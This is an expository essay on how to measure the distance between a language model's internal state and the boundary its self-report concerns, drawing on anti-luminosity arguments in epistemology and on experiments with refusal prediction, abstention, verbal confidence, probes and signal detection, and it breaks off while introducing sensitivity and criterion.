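# Measuring how close a language model's internal state lies to the boundary its self-report is about

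## Why self-reports are expected to fail near boundaries

A self-report is a statement that a speaker makes about its own state, disposition or likely behaviour, which is called the report's target. Large language models produce self-reports when asked, for example, whether they would refuse a task, whether they know an answer, or which of two states they are in. A decision boundary separates cases where the target condition holds from cases where it does not. Philosophical work on the limits of self-knowledge gives some reason to expect that self-reports fail mostly close to such boundaries. To test this, researchers need to measure how close each case lies to the boundary. They have several candidate measures, none of them straightforward.

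Refusal is one example. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave each model the same requests in fresh conversations and recorded whether it refused. The requests ranged from harmless to plainly criminal, each in three wordings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 98.8% of the time on requests it almost always answered and 96.5% of the time on requests it almost always refused. Its accuracy fell to about 78% on requests where its behaviour was mixed. On a question about the chemical ratios in common explosives, which it refused about half the time, its predictions were no better than chance.

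### How a model answers, and what a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the sampling temperature, which the operator sets. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no, "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1, and every other token's logit is too low to matter. The model answers yes 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero. The logits are the same throughout, so a model can give a steady answer at low temperature even when the logits for "Yes" and "No"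 are close.

Before a model produces logits, it passes its tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden activations. The larger version of OLMo 3, an openly published model, has 64 layers and keeps 5,120 numbers per token at each. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from such a list without changing the model. The usual probe sorts lists into two classes. It multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between the two classes is therefore a flat surface in the space of activations, and each list is a point at some distance from it.

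A probe can recover information from a model's activations even when the model does not report it accurately. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3's activations at one of nine sentences, without changing the text, and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe picked the right sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model answered correctly in 11.1%, which is chance with nine options. For the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. Rubin and colleagues caution that a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the same information when it answers. Their probe's 37.2% accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights supports this caution.

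Probes are one way to measure a model's state separately from its report. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses another with 21 open models, comparing the probability a model assigns to a string of words (the state) with its answer to a direct question about those words (the report). Philosophers who write about human feelings have no such independent measurement to check a report against, so they argue from the structure of the situation.

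### The anti-luminosity argument

Timothy Williamson set out the central argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is thereby in a position to know that they are in it. He argues that hardly any condition of interest is luminous, not even being in pain or feeling cold, which look like the best candidates.

Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives a clean version of his example under the name Cold Morning. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Her powers of discrimination are limited, and she notices no change over a single millisecond. Her confidence that she feels cold drains away gradually. Number the milliseconds from 0 at dawn to n at noon. The argument then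 has four premises:

- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at moment i, she knows at moment i that she feels cold.
- **Margin for error:** if she knows at moment i that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at moment i + 1.
- **Beginning:** she feels cold at moment 0.
- **End:** she does not feel cold at moment n.

These premises cannot all be true. She feels cold at moment 0, so by luminosity she knows it, and by the margin premise she feels cold at moment 1. By luminosity she knows that too, so she feels cold at moment 2. Repeating this reasoning about twenty million times implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the last premise. The story stipulates that she feels cold at moment 0 and not at noon, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity.

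The reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, which concludes that a single grain is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Williamson's reply, discussed in Weatherson's *Luminous Margins* (2004), is that the margin premise starts from the woman's *knowing* that she feels cold but ends only with her feeling cold, so its instances do not chain together by themselves. Luminosity has to supply the knowledge at every step, which is why Williamson rejects luminosity rather than the premise. Weatherson grants that this keeps the premise out of paradox, but adds that it gives no reason to believe the premise.

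If the argument works, then at the last moment when the woman feels cold, she cannot know that she does. The argument does not rule out her knowing it at dawn, when she is freezing and can know it perfectly well. Weatherson observes that the counterexamples to luminosity that come out of the proof "are always borderline cases". Srinivasan prefers the word "liminal", because the point does not depend on vague language. If we stipulate that someone feels cold if and only if she has at least 100 units of some sensation, the line is sharp, but a person with exactly 100 units is still a liminal case. This way of putting it is more useful for a language model, because its internal quantities are already numbers.

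### Where the margin comes from

Williamson supports the margin premise with the idea that knowledge has to be safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining. She doesn't know that a prankster has put up a screen outside that shows a picture of rain. She would have believed it was raining even if the rain had just stopped, so few people would call her belief knowledge, even though it is true.

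Safety alone does not imply the margin premise. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker points out that safety rules out only nearby false *beliefs*. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the same moment she stops feeling cold, the next moment contains no false belief, so her last belief looks safe. Adding the premise that whoever believes at one moment also believes at the next would fill this gap, but it is itself a sorites premise. At dawn she believes that she feels cold and at noon she does not, so she must stop believing it at some moment in between.

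Srinivasan fills the gap in the argument with a weaker assumption, that someone who believes a thing in one situation has at least some disposition to believe it in a very similar one. A person who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999, whether or not she ends up thinking it. So even if the woman on the cold morning happens to drop her belief as soon as it becomes false, there is another possible morning, barely different, on which she keeps it a moment too long. That possible mistake makes her last true belief unsafe. The result is a margin for error, a zone beside the boundary in which a true belief is too close to a false one to count as knowledge.

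This makes the argument depend on how coarse the believer's dispositions are. That seems right, and it helps anyone who studies language models, because an experimenter can routinely rerun a model on a slightly different input but cannot rerun a person's morning at a slightly different temperature.

### The objection that the state is part of the belief

Weatherson and Berker both suspect that the argument treats feelings as too independent of our beliefs about them. Perhaps feeling cold partly *constitutes* the belief that one feels cold. Weatherson imagines a Mr Davis in whom a single brain state is both the feeling and the belief about it. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it could not have been false, even close to the boundary. On a reasonable reading of safety, it is therefore safe. Berker needs only a weaker link, on which someone who has done everything she can to decide whether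 she feels cold will believe that she does only if she really does. He argues that assuming no such link exists begs the question against people who believe in luminosity, since the link is usually their reason for believing in it.

Srinivasan replies by moving from outright belief to degrees of confidence, as Williamson had done. In her example, Henrietta watches a full glass drain. Henrietta believes a claim when she is at least 80% confident of it, and she believes that the glass is at least half empty exactly when it is. Just before the halfway point, though, she is 79% confident that it is at least half empty, which is still false. If confidence is a readiness to rely on a claim when deciding what to do, she will sometimes act on that falsehood. Srinivasan concludes that when the glass reaches the halfway mark, Henrietta's true belief is not secure enough to be knowledge, even though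 her belief always matches the facts. The woman on the cold morning could avoid this problem only if her confidence dropped abruptly at the boundary, but when creatures like us are very confident in one situation, we are disposed to be nearly as confident in the next.

Berker thinks this requirement is too demanding. No real light that turns red when a room gets warmer than a set temperature changes colour instantly, yet people rely on such lights and are right to. The argument is that we should not ask more of a mind. Both sides are now relying on intuitions about the words "reliable" and "know", and more examples of this kind seem unlikely to settle the disagreement.

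Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, offer a way round. They side with the critics in rejecting the safety condition on confidence, and reach Williamson's conclusion anyway. On their account, a person's confidence in a claim is the chance that she relies on it across nearby situations, and an ideally reliable person relies on it in just those nearby situations where it is true. Put coldness on a scale from 0 to 1, let feeling cold begin above a cutoff c, and count all situations within a distance d as nearby and equally likely. For a case at position i, less than d from the cutoff, ideal confidence that one feels cold is then

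(i + d − c) / 2d

Ideal confidence is 0.5 at the cutoff c and reaches 1 only at a distance d above it. Suppose that c = 0.7, d = 0.1, and knowledge requires confidence above 0.7. Someone at 0.71 feels cold, but her ideal confidence is only 0.55. It does not reach 0.7 until she is at 0.74, so between 0.70 and 0.74 even an ideally reliable person feels cold without knowing it.

The exact figures depend on simplifying assumptions, especially that the threshold for knowledge is the same number as the cutoff for cold and lies above one half. Still, one can now calculate the margin's width, which grows with d. Their notion of confidence also suits machines well, because the chance of relying on a claim across nearby situations is close to something one can estimate by running a model many times. *Anti-luminosity*, a paper on the same example, also finds Williamson's argument inadequate but keeps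 its conclusion, refuting the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold.

The objection from constitution probably has less force for language models than for feelings. Weatherson concedes that Williamson's argument succeeds for states that do not come with a belief about themselves, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness. Refusal looks like such a state. In Gondil's experiment, the prediction and the refusal come from separate runs of the model, neither is part of the other, and nothing guarantees that they flip at the same point. A model's report about the word it is about to produce might be more closely tied to that word, because the same logits could drive both.

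### From missing knowledge to wrong reports

The anti-luminosity argument does not by itself predict any errors, because it is about knowledge, and a report can be true without amounting to knowledge. For example, the woman who says "I feel cold" at the last moment she feels cold is right. Merlo notes in *Privileged access without luminosity* that someone could accept the whole argument and still hold that people's beliefs about their own minds are never wrong. Near the boundary, a sensible person may form no belief about whether she feels cold, because neither answer seems clearly right to her. A language model that declined to answer in every close case would likewise lack knowledge there but make no errors.

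Error clustering, a rate of wrong reports that rises towards the boundary, follows only if we also assume that reports are noisy in a particular way. Suppose that a report depends on an internal reading of where the case lies, and that this reading is off by a random amount, usually a small one. The report is then wrong only when the error is larger than the distance to the boundary and in its direction, which happens often in close cases and hardly ever in distant ones. Many measuring devices plausibly work this way, but a model's reports need not. Wrong reports could also be spread evenly over all distances or lean towards one answer.

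The noise may also come from the behaviour being predicted. Gondil has about three responses per request, one for each wording, so the requests that a model usually answers are typically ones it refused once in three tries. A model that always predicted "I will answer" for that group would be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% on the group, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%, though on a small number of requests. Most of the fall from near-perfect accuracy is therefore what we would expect if a model could predict its usual behaviour but not the outcome of a particular run. Gondil similarly attributes the drop more to real variability in the behaviour than to a failure of introspection.

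With three tries per request, the refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the near absence of rates between 40% and 60% does not support Gondil's further inference that models are rarely torn. The explosives question presumably had a different number of tries.

### What counts as a similar case

Safety, the margin premise and the assumption about noise all rely on some notion of which cases are close to each other, and an obvious way to judge closeness can be badly wrong. The requests in Gondil's dataset were assigned harm levels from 1 to 5 in advance, with level 3 as the borderline. The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Claude Sonnet 4, the older of the two Claude models, wrongly predicted its own behaviour on 9.0% of level 3 requests and 20.7% of level 4 requests. The refusal rates put the boundary at level 4, so errors peaked near the boundary, as the philosophers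 would expect. Treating the labels as distances would wrongly suggest that errors peak away from it.

Philosophers have not agreed on a standard of nearness either. Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, argues that the standard varies with the subject and the purpose. Someone who does not believe that 7 is prime hardly knows that 5 is, while a mistake about whether 1,321 is prime seems harmless to that knowledge. Closeness on the number line would explain this difference. But Egré also suggests counting two primes as similar when showing that each is prime takes about the same amount of calculation. This second measure depends on the method the believer uses, and its results may differ from those of the first.

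Merlo faces the same choice when he considers Keith DeRose's weakened form of luminosity, on which one can know that one is in a state whenever one is "not even close" to being out of it. If an objective standard determines what counts as close, it may not match the closeness that matters for knowledge. If closeness depends instead on the subject's own confidence, the principle is no longer a substantive claim about which states one can know one is in.

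In a footnote, Srinivasan says that what makes a case "sufficiently similar" is a vexed question. Williamson himself holds that judgements about similarity cannot be separated from judgements about who knows what. A defender of luminosity can therefore always insist that the last cold moment and the first moment after it are too different to count as neighbours. Srinivasan finds this reply unconvincing but admits that it is available. Experimenters, unlike philosophers, cannot leave the similarity question open, because if two cases count as close when reports about them fail, errors cluster at the boundary by definition. A measure of distance therefore has to be defined independently of the reports it will be used to judge.

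## Which boundary a report is about

Researchers have to specify a boundary before they can measure how close a case lies to it. A single question usually involves several boundaries, and a case can lie close to one and far from the others. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that includes a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The correct answer is Michael Sugeno, and the other options are Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

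### Four boundaries in one question

When a model answers this question, at least four things can change:

- **Choice boundary:** the model's preferred option changes, say from Sugeno to Tanaka.
- **Correctness boundary:** the model's answer goes from right to wrong.
- **Internal boundary:** the model's activations change category, for example from a pattern that usually precedes an answer to one that usually precedes "I don't know".
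- **Abstention boundary:** the model stops committing to an answer and declines to give one.

A self-report can be about any of these boundaries. "I would pick Sugeno" is about the model's choice, "my answer is right" is about correctness, and "I would rather pass" is about abstention. The invented probabilities below show how the boundaries differ.

| State of the model | Sugeno (correct) | Tanaka | Pauling | Golden Gate |
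|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn between Sugeno and Tanaka | 48% | 46% | 4% | 2% |
| Torn between Tanaka and Pauling | 8% | 46% | 44% | 2% |
| Fairly sure of Sugeno | 74% | 12% | 9% | 5% |

Suppose the model prefers the most probable option but declines to answer if that option's probability is below 74%. If it gives Sugeno and Tanaka nearly equal probability, it is close to both the choice boundary and the correctness boundary, because a small change would switch its preferred option from the right answer to a wrong one. It is far from the abstention boundary because its top option has a probability of 48%, well below 74%.

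A model undecided between Tanaka and Pauling is just as close to the choice boundary, but it is far from the correctness boundary because both names are wrong. It would be hard for this model to predict which name it prefers, but easy to predict that the name will be wrong. The model that is fairly sure of Sugeno has a settled and correct choice, but it could either answer or decline to answer.

None of these probabilities locates the internal boundary. For that, researchers have to look at activations.

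These distinctions are easy to overlook because the boundaries sometimes coincide. If a question has only two possible answers and the model has to pick one, its choice flips exactly where its answer stops being correct.

### Where a model stops answering

Kumaran and colleagues studied the abstention boundary in four phases, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They took 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each four options.

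In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. A model's calibrated confidence is the probability of the option it chose, after the researchers rescaled the logits so that probabilities matched accuracy on a separate set of questions. Its verbal confidence is the level it picked in another run, when they showed it its own answer and gave it ten levels to choose from, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

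In the second phase, the models could also pass. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o passed on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · Conf + β_D · Diff), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

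Conf is the calibrated confidence from the first phase. Diff is meant to capture difficulty but is higher for easier questions: it is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that gave the right answer. The fit supplies the three β values. Since σ(0) is one half, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero. Solving for Conf gives the indifference point:

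T50 = −(β₀ + β_D · Diff) / β_C

For Gemma 3, β₀ is 2.692, β_C is −5.575 and β_D is −0.837. At the average Diff of 0.66, the indifference point is about 38% for Gemma 3 and about 74% for DeepSeek. If both models are 50% confident that Sugeno won the award, and the question is of average difficulty, Gemma 3 is 12 points above its indifference point and DeepSeek is 24 points below its own. Their probabilities of abstaining are 34% and 79%. Conf minus T50 is therefore a signed distance from the abstention boundary, and two models with the same confidence can be on opposite sides of it.

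This distance depends on which regression is used to locate the boundary. Kumaran and colleagues report an indifference point of about 77% confidence for GPT-4o, but their published coefficients for a regression with confidence as the only predictor put it at 56% (2.746 / 4.871). The higher figure roughly fits their largest regression, which also includes features of the question's wording and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. A question with confidence between 56% and 77% is therefore above the boundary under one regression and below it under the other.

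The boundary is also very gradual. GPT-4o's confidence has to rise by about 55 points for its chance of abstaining to fall from 80% to 20%. The slope is gradual because questions with the same confidence differ in ways that the equation leaves out. Random sampling doesn't contribute, because GPT-4o always gave its most probable answer. Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty did, but a question at the fitted boundary may still be far from the point where the model would change its decision on it.

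### Moving the case and moving the boundary

The third phase used steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The researchers averaged Gemma 3's activations over 25 high-confidence cases, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence cases, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model handled 500 other questions. Gemma 3 abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

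This shows that the vector controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that the vector represents confidence, because the researchers ranked cases by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. A vector built from that ranking partly contrasts a tendency to answer with a tendency to abstain, so one would expect it to affect abstention even if it doesn't represent confidence.

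Their analysis of the mechanism attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in the probabilities and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention, so steering mostly moved the cases relative to the boundary, but it also moved the boundary.

Instructions move the boundary too. In the fourth phase, the prompt gave a confidence level below which the model should abstain, ranging from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o followed this instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time once the stated level reached about 46%. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 hardly abstained until the level reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the top level. An abstention boundary therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a distance measured under one prompt may be wrong under another.

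### Tests that do without self-reports

If a model declines to answer the questions it would get wrong, it seems to be using some knowledge of its own state, even if it never describes that state. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests for this with two games. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or handing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's answers in an earlier test, adjusting for surface features such as topic and question length.

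Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between answering correctly in the earlier test and choosing to answer in the game never exceeded 0.3. Decisions about whether to answer or delegate correlated more strongly with the entropy of the earlier answer, a measure of how widely the model's probability was spread over the options. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Part of the difference is probably an artefact, because correctness has only two values, whereas entropy is continuous. Still, the result suggests that delegation depends on how unsettled the choice is, even where that is a poor guide to correctness. Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as either measure.

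When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given before. The change of setting had moved these cases across the choice boundary, so their distance from it in the earlier test no longer applied.

Models also place their thresholds differently. An interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was much the same in a version without a teammate, where the model could pass. A model can follow its own confidence closely and still pass too often because its threshold is too high, so passing too often doesn't necessarily mean that the model has misjudged its own state.

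Ackerman's Second Chance Game is about the choice boundary instead. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. After allowing for changes that a neutral prompt also produced, the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. The models that did well were not the ones that did well at delegating, which suggests that knowing *whether* one knows an answer and knowing *which* answer one would give are separate abilities.

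### Where verbal confidence comes from

In the four-phase study, verbal confidence and calibrated confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it carried information about abstention that the answer probabilities lacked.

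*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two differ. The paper traces verbal confidence, mainly in Gemma 3, to the line break straight after the answer. Steering the activations there raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token, had no such effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

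The model seems to form this assessment before anyone asks for it and to retrieve it later. When the researchers blocked the token that produces the confidence rating from attending directly to the question and answer, the rating changed no more than in a control condition. A combination of six measures based on answer probabilities explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. So a model's reported confidence depends mostly on a state that forms after it answers, and the probabilities that produced the answer are a poor substitute for that state.

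### Commitment and correctness

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is about the correctness of its answer, as it seems to be. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the stated confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

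The comparison uses a score called AUROC. For correctness, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For abstention, it is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that the model stands by has higher confidence than one that it withdraws. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decision–truth gap is the difference between the two:

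Δ_DT = AUROC_abstention − AUROC_correctness

Gemma 4 on the SimpleQA questions is a striking case. Its verbal confidence predicted the later decision with a score of 0.80 but predicted correctness with a score of only 0.53, for a gap of about 0.26. Kumaran calculated gaps for four models on two sets of questions:

| Confidence signal | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, as one of ten levels | +0.05 | +0.26 |
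| Verbal, as a number from 0 to 100 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Calibrated log-probability | −0.06 | +0.14 |

Calibrated log-probability is the same measure that the earlier study called calibrated confidence. Its gap was close to zero in most cases, but it did not always differ much from the gap for verbal confidence. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the gap was +0.10 for log-probability and +0.12 for verbal confidence on the ten-level scale. The pattern for verbal confidence was similar in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

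A positive gap doesn't by itself show that verbal confidence is about anything other than correctness. If a doctor operates exactly when she is at least 60% sure of a diagnosis, her confidence perfectly predicts whether she operates. This is true even if she is honestly estimating whether her diagnoses are right and they are often wrong.

Kumaran therefore sets out two accounts. In both, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. In Account 1, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of a signal about truth, z_T. In Account 2, it is the sum of z_T and a separate readiness to commit, z_D, which is unrelated to correctness. To test these accounts, Kumaran used log-probability as a stand-in for z_T and subtracted the part of verbal confidence that log-probability could predict. The remainder should predict neither correctness nor abstention if it is only noise, as in Account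 1, but should predict abstention alone if it contains z_D, as in Account 2.

The median scores for the ten-level scale were 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which fits Account 2. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed verbal confidence from log-probability, the remainder still predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

The test has a problem, though. The noise in Account 1 fails to predict abstention only if it affects the report but not the decision. If the model applies its threshold to the noisy signal, the noise will push some cases over the threshold, and the remainder will predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is also the pattern expected under Account 2. A model that misjudged its answers, then reported and acted on that misjudgement, would produce the same result as one with a separate readiness to commit.

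Kumaran also argues that the remainder sometimes predicted correctness worse than chance, which a leftover truth signal should not do. But arithmetic alone can produce this result. Many cases have the same verbal confidence, and subtracting a multiple of log-probability from tied cases ranks the likeliest answers lowest. In an extreme example, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 in over 98% of its valid responses on one question set. Log-probability predicted correctness there with a score of 0.80, so reversing its ranking would give 0.20, and the remainder scored 0.215. Kumaran sets that example aside as degenerate, but a ten-level scale also produces many ties.

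These objections don't change the finding that, in the models that answered without written reasoning, adding verbal confidence to log-probability improved predictions of abstention a good deal and predictions of correctness very little. Whether one calls what it adds a readiness to commit or a persistent misjudgement, verbal confidence is a better guide to which side of the abstention boundary a case is on than to whether the answer is right. Kumaran warns more generally that a self-report may track something other than what it appears to be about.

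The same study offers evidence of an internal boundary. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. On cases held out from training, one probe predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with a score of 0.66. The cases formed two peaks along the decision probe's direction. The smaller peak held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

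Two peaks would mean that few cases lie near the internal boundary, even though calibrated confidence makes the switch to abstaining look very gradual. But the peaks could partly be a product of training, because a probe with thousands of weights can force two groups apart among the 2,000 or so cases it was trained on. The high score on held-out cases is safer evidence, and it suggests that much of the apparent gradualness arises because confidence measures the internal state only roughly.

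### What a distance measure has to do

A useful measure must use the boundary that the report is about. If a model reports that it would pass on the award question, the relevant distance is to the abstention boundary under the prompt that will test the claim. Even a small change to that prompt can affect how often the model abstains. When Kumaran removed a warning to be careful, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72.2% to 34.6%. An experimenter who measured distance under one prompt and behaviour under the other would put many cases on the wrong side of the boundary. Using the correctness boundary would be worse, because accurate reports about passing could look like random errors.

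The measure also needs a sign to show which side of the boundary the state is on. Entropy, for example, shows how evenly the model's probability is split between Sugeno and Tanaka, but not which is more likely. The sign matters when errors are one-sided. A model that always reports that it would answer is wrong whenever it would in fact pass and right otherwise. If the two sides have equally many cases at each distance, an unsigned measure shows a 50% error rate throughout, which looks like uniform noise. A signed measure reveals the systematic bias because it shows that all the errors are on the pass side.

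A distance measure must put cases in the right order, giving smaller distances to those closer to the boundary. The probability of the top answer can fail this test. Suppose a model gives Sugeno 70% and Tanaka 30% in one version of a question, and in another gives Sugeno 68% and the other three options 11%, 11% and 10%. The top answer has a higher probability in the first version, but its lead over the nearest rival is only 40 points, compared with 57 in the second. The first version is therefore closer to the choice boundary, which is one reason to compare the scores of competing answers directly. Correct order is enough to tell whether errors become more common towards a boundary. Estimating the width of a margin for error, as Goldstein and Waxman's formula does, also requires the differences between distances to be meaningful.

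Finally, the distance has to be measured independently of the report. This rule is easy to break by accident, for example by asking a model the same question about itself ten times and treating the case as borderline if the reports disagree. This method is circular because it uses the reports to measure the distance. Suppose a model's reports about whether it would pass are coin tosses for questions in French and always right for questions in English, and that the French questions are no closer to the abstention boundary than the English ones. The reports disagree on the French questions, so the method labels those "near" and the English ones "far". The error rate is then 50% for near cases and zero for far ones, which looks like perfect error clustering even though the errors have nothing to do with the boundary.

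Repeating the *target behaviour* avoids this problem. One can count how often the model passes in separate runs, without asking it for a prediction, much as Gondil counted refusals. If the philosophers are right about borderline cases, the distance should still be related to the accuracy of the reports, but the method no longer guarantees it.

A measurement can also be circular if researchers take it too late. In the fourth phase of the abstention study, abstention had a correlation of −0.69 with GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase and −0.91 with its confidence during the fourth phase. The later confidence is a worse measure of distance despite its stronger correlation. Kumaran and colleagues found that by then the instructed threshold had almost no separate influence, and concluded that the later confidence already reflected the decision. Activations recorded after a model has been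 asked about itself carry a similar risk, because the question may change them.

Verbal confidence is a doubtful measure of distance for the same reason. It is also a self-report, and if it draws on the same stored assessment as another report, such as "I know this", a mistake in that assessment will affect both. The model will then state high confidence when it wrongly says that it knows, and those errors will seem to lie far from the boundary.

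## What error patterns look like once distance is known

If researchers could measure signed distance perfectly, every case would have a number x, positive when the target condition holds and negative when it does not. They could then work out how often a model's reports are wrong at each distance. A simple mathematical model of a reporter shows what they would find if the errors clustered at the boundary, were uniform noise, or came from systematic bias.

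### Four reporters with the same accuracy

The reporter answers yes or no to a question such as "Would you refuse this request?" The right answer is yes when x is above zero. The reporter has only a noisy reading of x, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The reporter adds a fixed bias, b, to the reading and says yes if the total is above zero. On a fraction λ of cases, it ignores the reading and flips a fair coin. Its probability of saying yes is

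P(yes | x) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · Φ((x + b) / σ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The first term comes from the coin, which lands on yes half the time, and the second from the noisy reading.

When x is below zero, a yes is an error, so the same formula gives the error rate. When x is above zero, a no is an error, and the error rate is one minus the formula:

λ/2 + (1 − λ) · Φ(−(x + b) / σ)

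If noise is the only problem, both expressions reduce to Φ(−|x| / σ). The error rate is then 50% at the boundary, 16% at a distance of σ and 2% at 2σ, so errors cluster near the boundary. If the coin is the only problem, the error rate is λ/2 at every distance, which is uniform noise. If a positive bias is the only problem, the reporter is always wrong when x is between −b and 0, and right everywhere else.

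If the cases are spread evenly from −5 to 5, noise alone gives an average error rate of about 0.08σ, so σ = 1.25 produces 10% errors. Coin flips with λ = 0.2 also produce 10%, as does a bias of b = 1, because a tenth of the cases lie between −1 and 0. A fourth reporter reads x perfectly, but on a random 20% of cases it says yes regardless of the reading. It is wrong on a fifth of the cases below zero and none above, or 10% overall.

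| Reporter | x from −5 to −1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 | x from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading (σ = 1.25) | 4% | 35% | 35% | 4% |
| Coin flips (λ = 0.2) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shifted threshold (b = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant lean towards yes | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

All four reporters are right 90% of the time, so total accuracy cannot distinguish them. Unsigned distance distinguishes only some of them. Within a distance of 1 on either side of the boundary, the error rate is 35% for clustering, 50% for the shifted threshold, and 10% for both coin flips and the constant lean. The shifted threshold therefore looks like a strong case of clustering, and the constant lean looks exactly like coin flips. The sign of x distinguishes the reporters in each pair.

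A shifted threshold and a constant lean are both systematic biases, but they have different causes. With a shifted threshold, the reports separate cases perfectly, but at the wrong point. We would expect this if the reports were about a slightly different boundary, such as refusal under a stricter prompt, and moving the threshold by one unit would remove every error. The errors from a constant lean don't depend on where the threshold is, so moving it would only add new ones.

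Some clustering of errors near the boundary is almost guaranteed if one looks at close enough cases. Just below zero, the error rate is the probability of a yes, and just above zero it is the probability of a no. If the probability of a yes changes smoothly with distance, these two error rates must add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The coin-flipping reporter avoids this only because its probability of saying yes jumps from 10% to 90% at zero. Srinivasan finds such a jump surprising in people, and it would be equally surprising in a language model. Experiments can establish how wide the zone of frequent errors is and how many errors remain outside it.

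### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long had a method for separating how well an observer distinguishes two conditions from how readily the observer says yes. David Green and John Swets set it out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). The method starts from two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of yes reports among cases where the condition holds, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of yes reports among cases where it does not. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and criterion, c, are then

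d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

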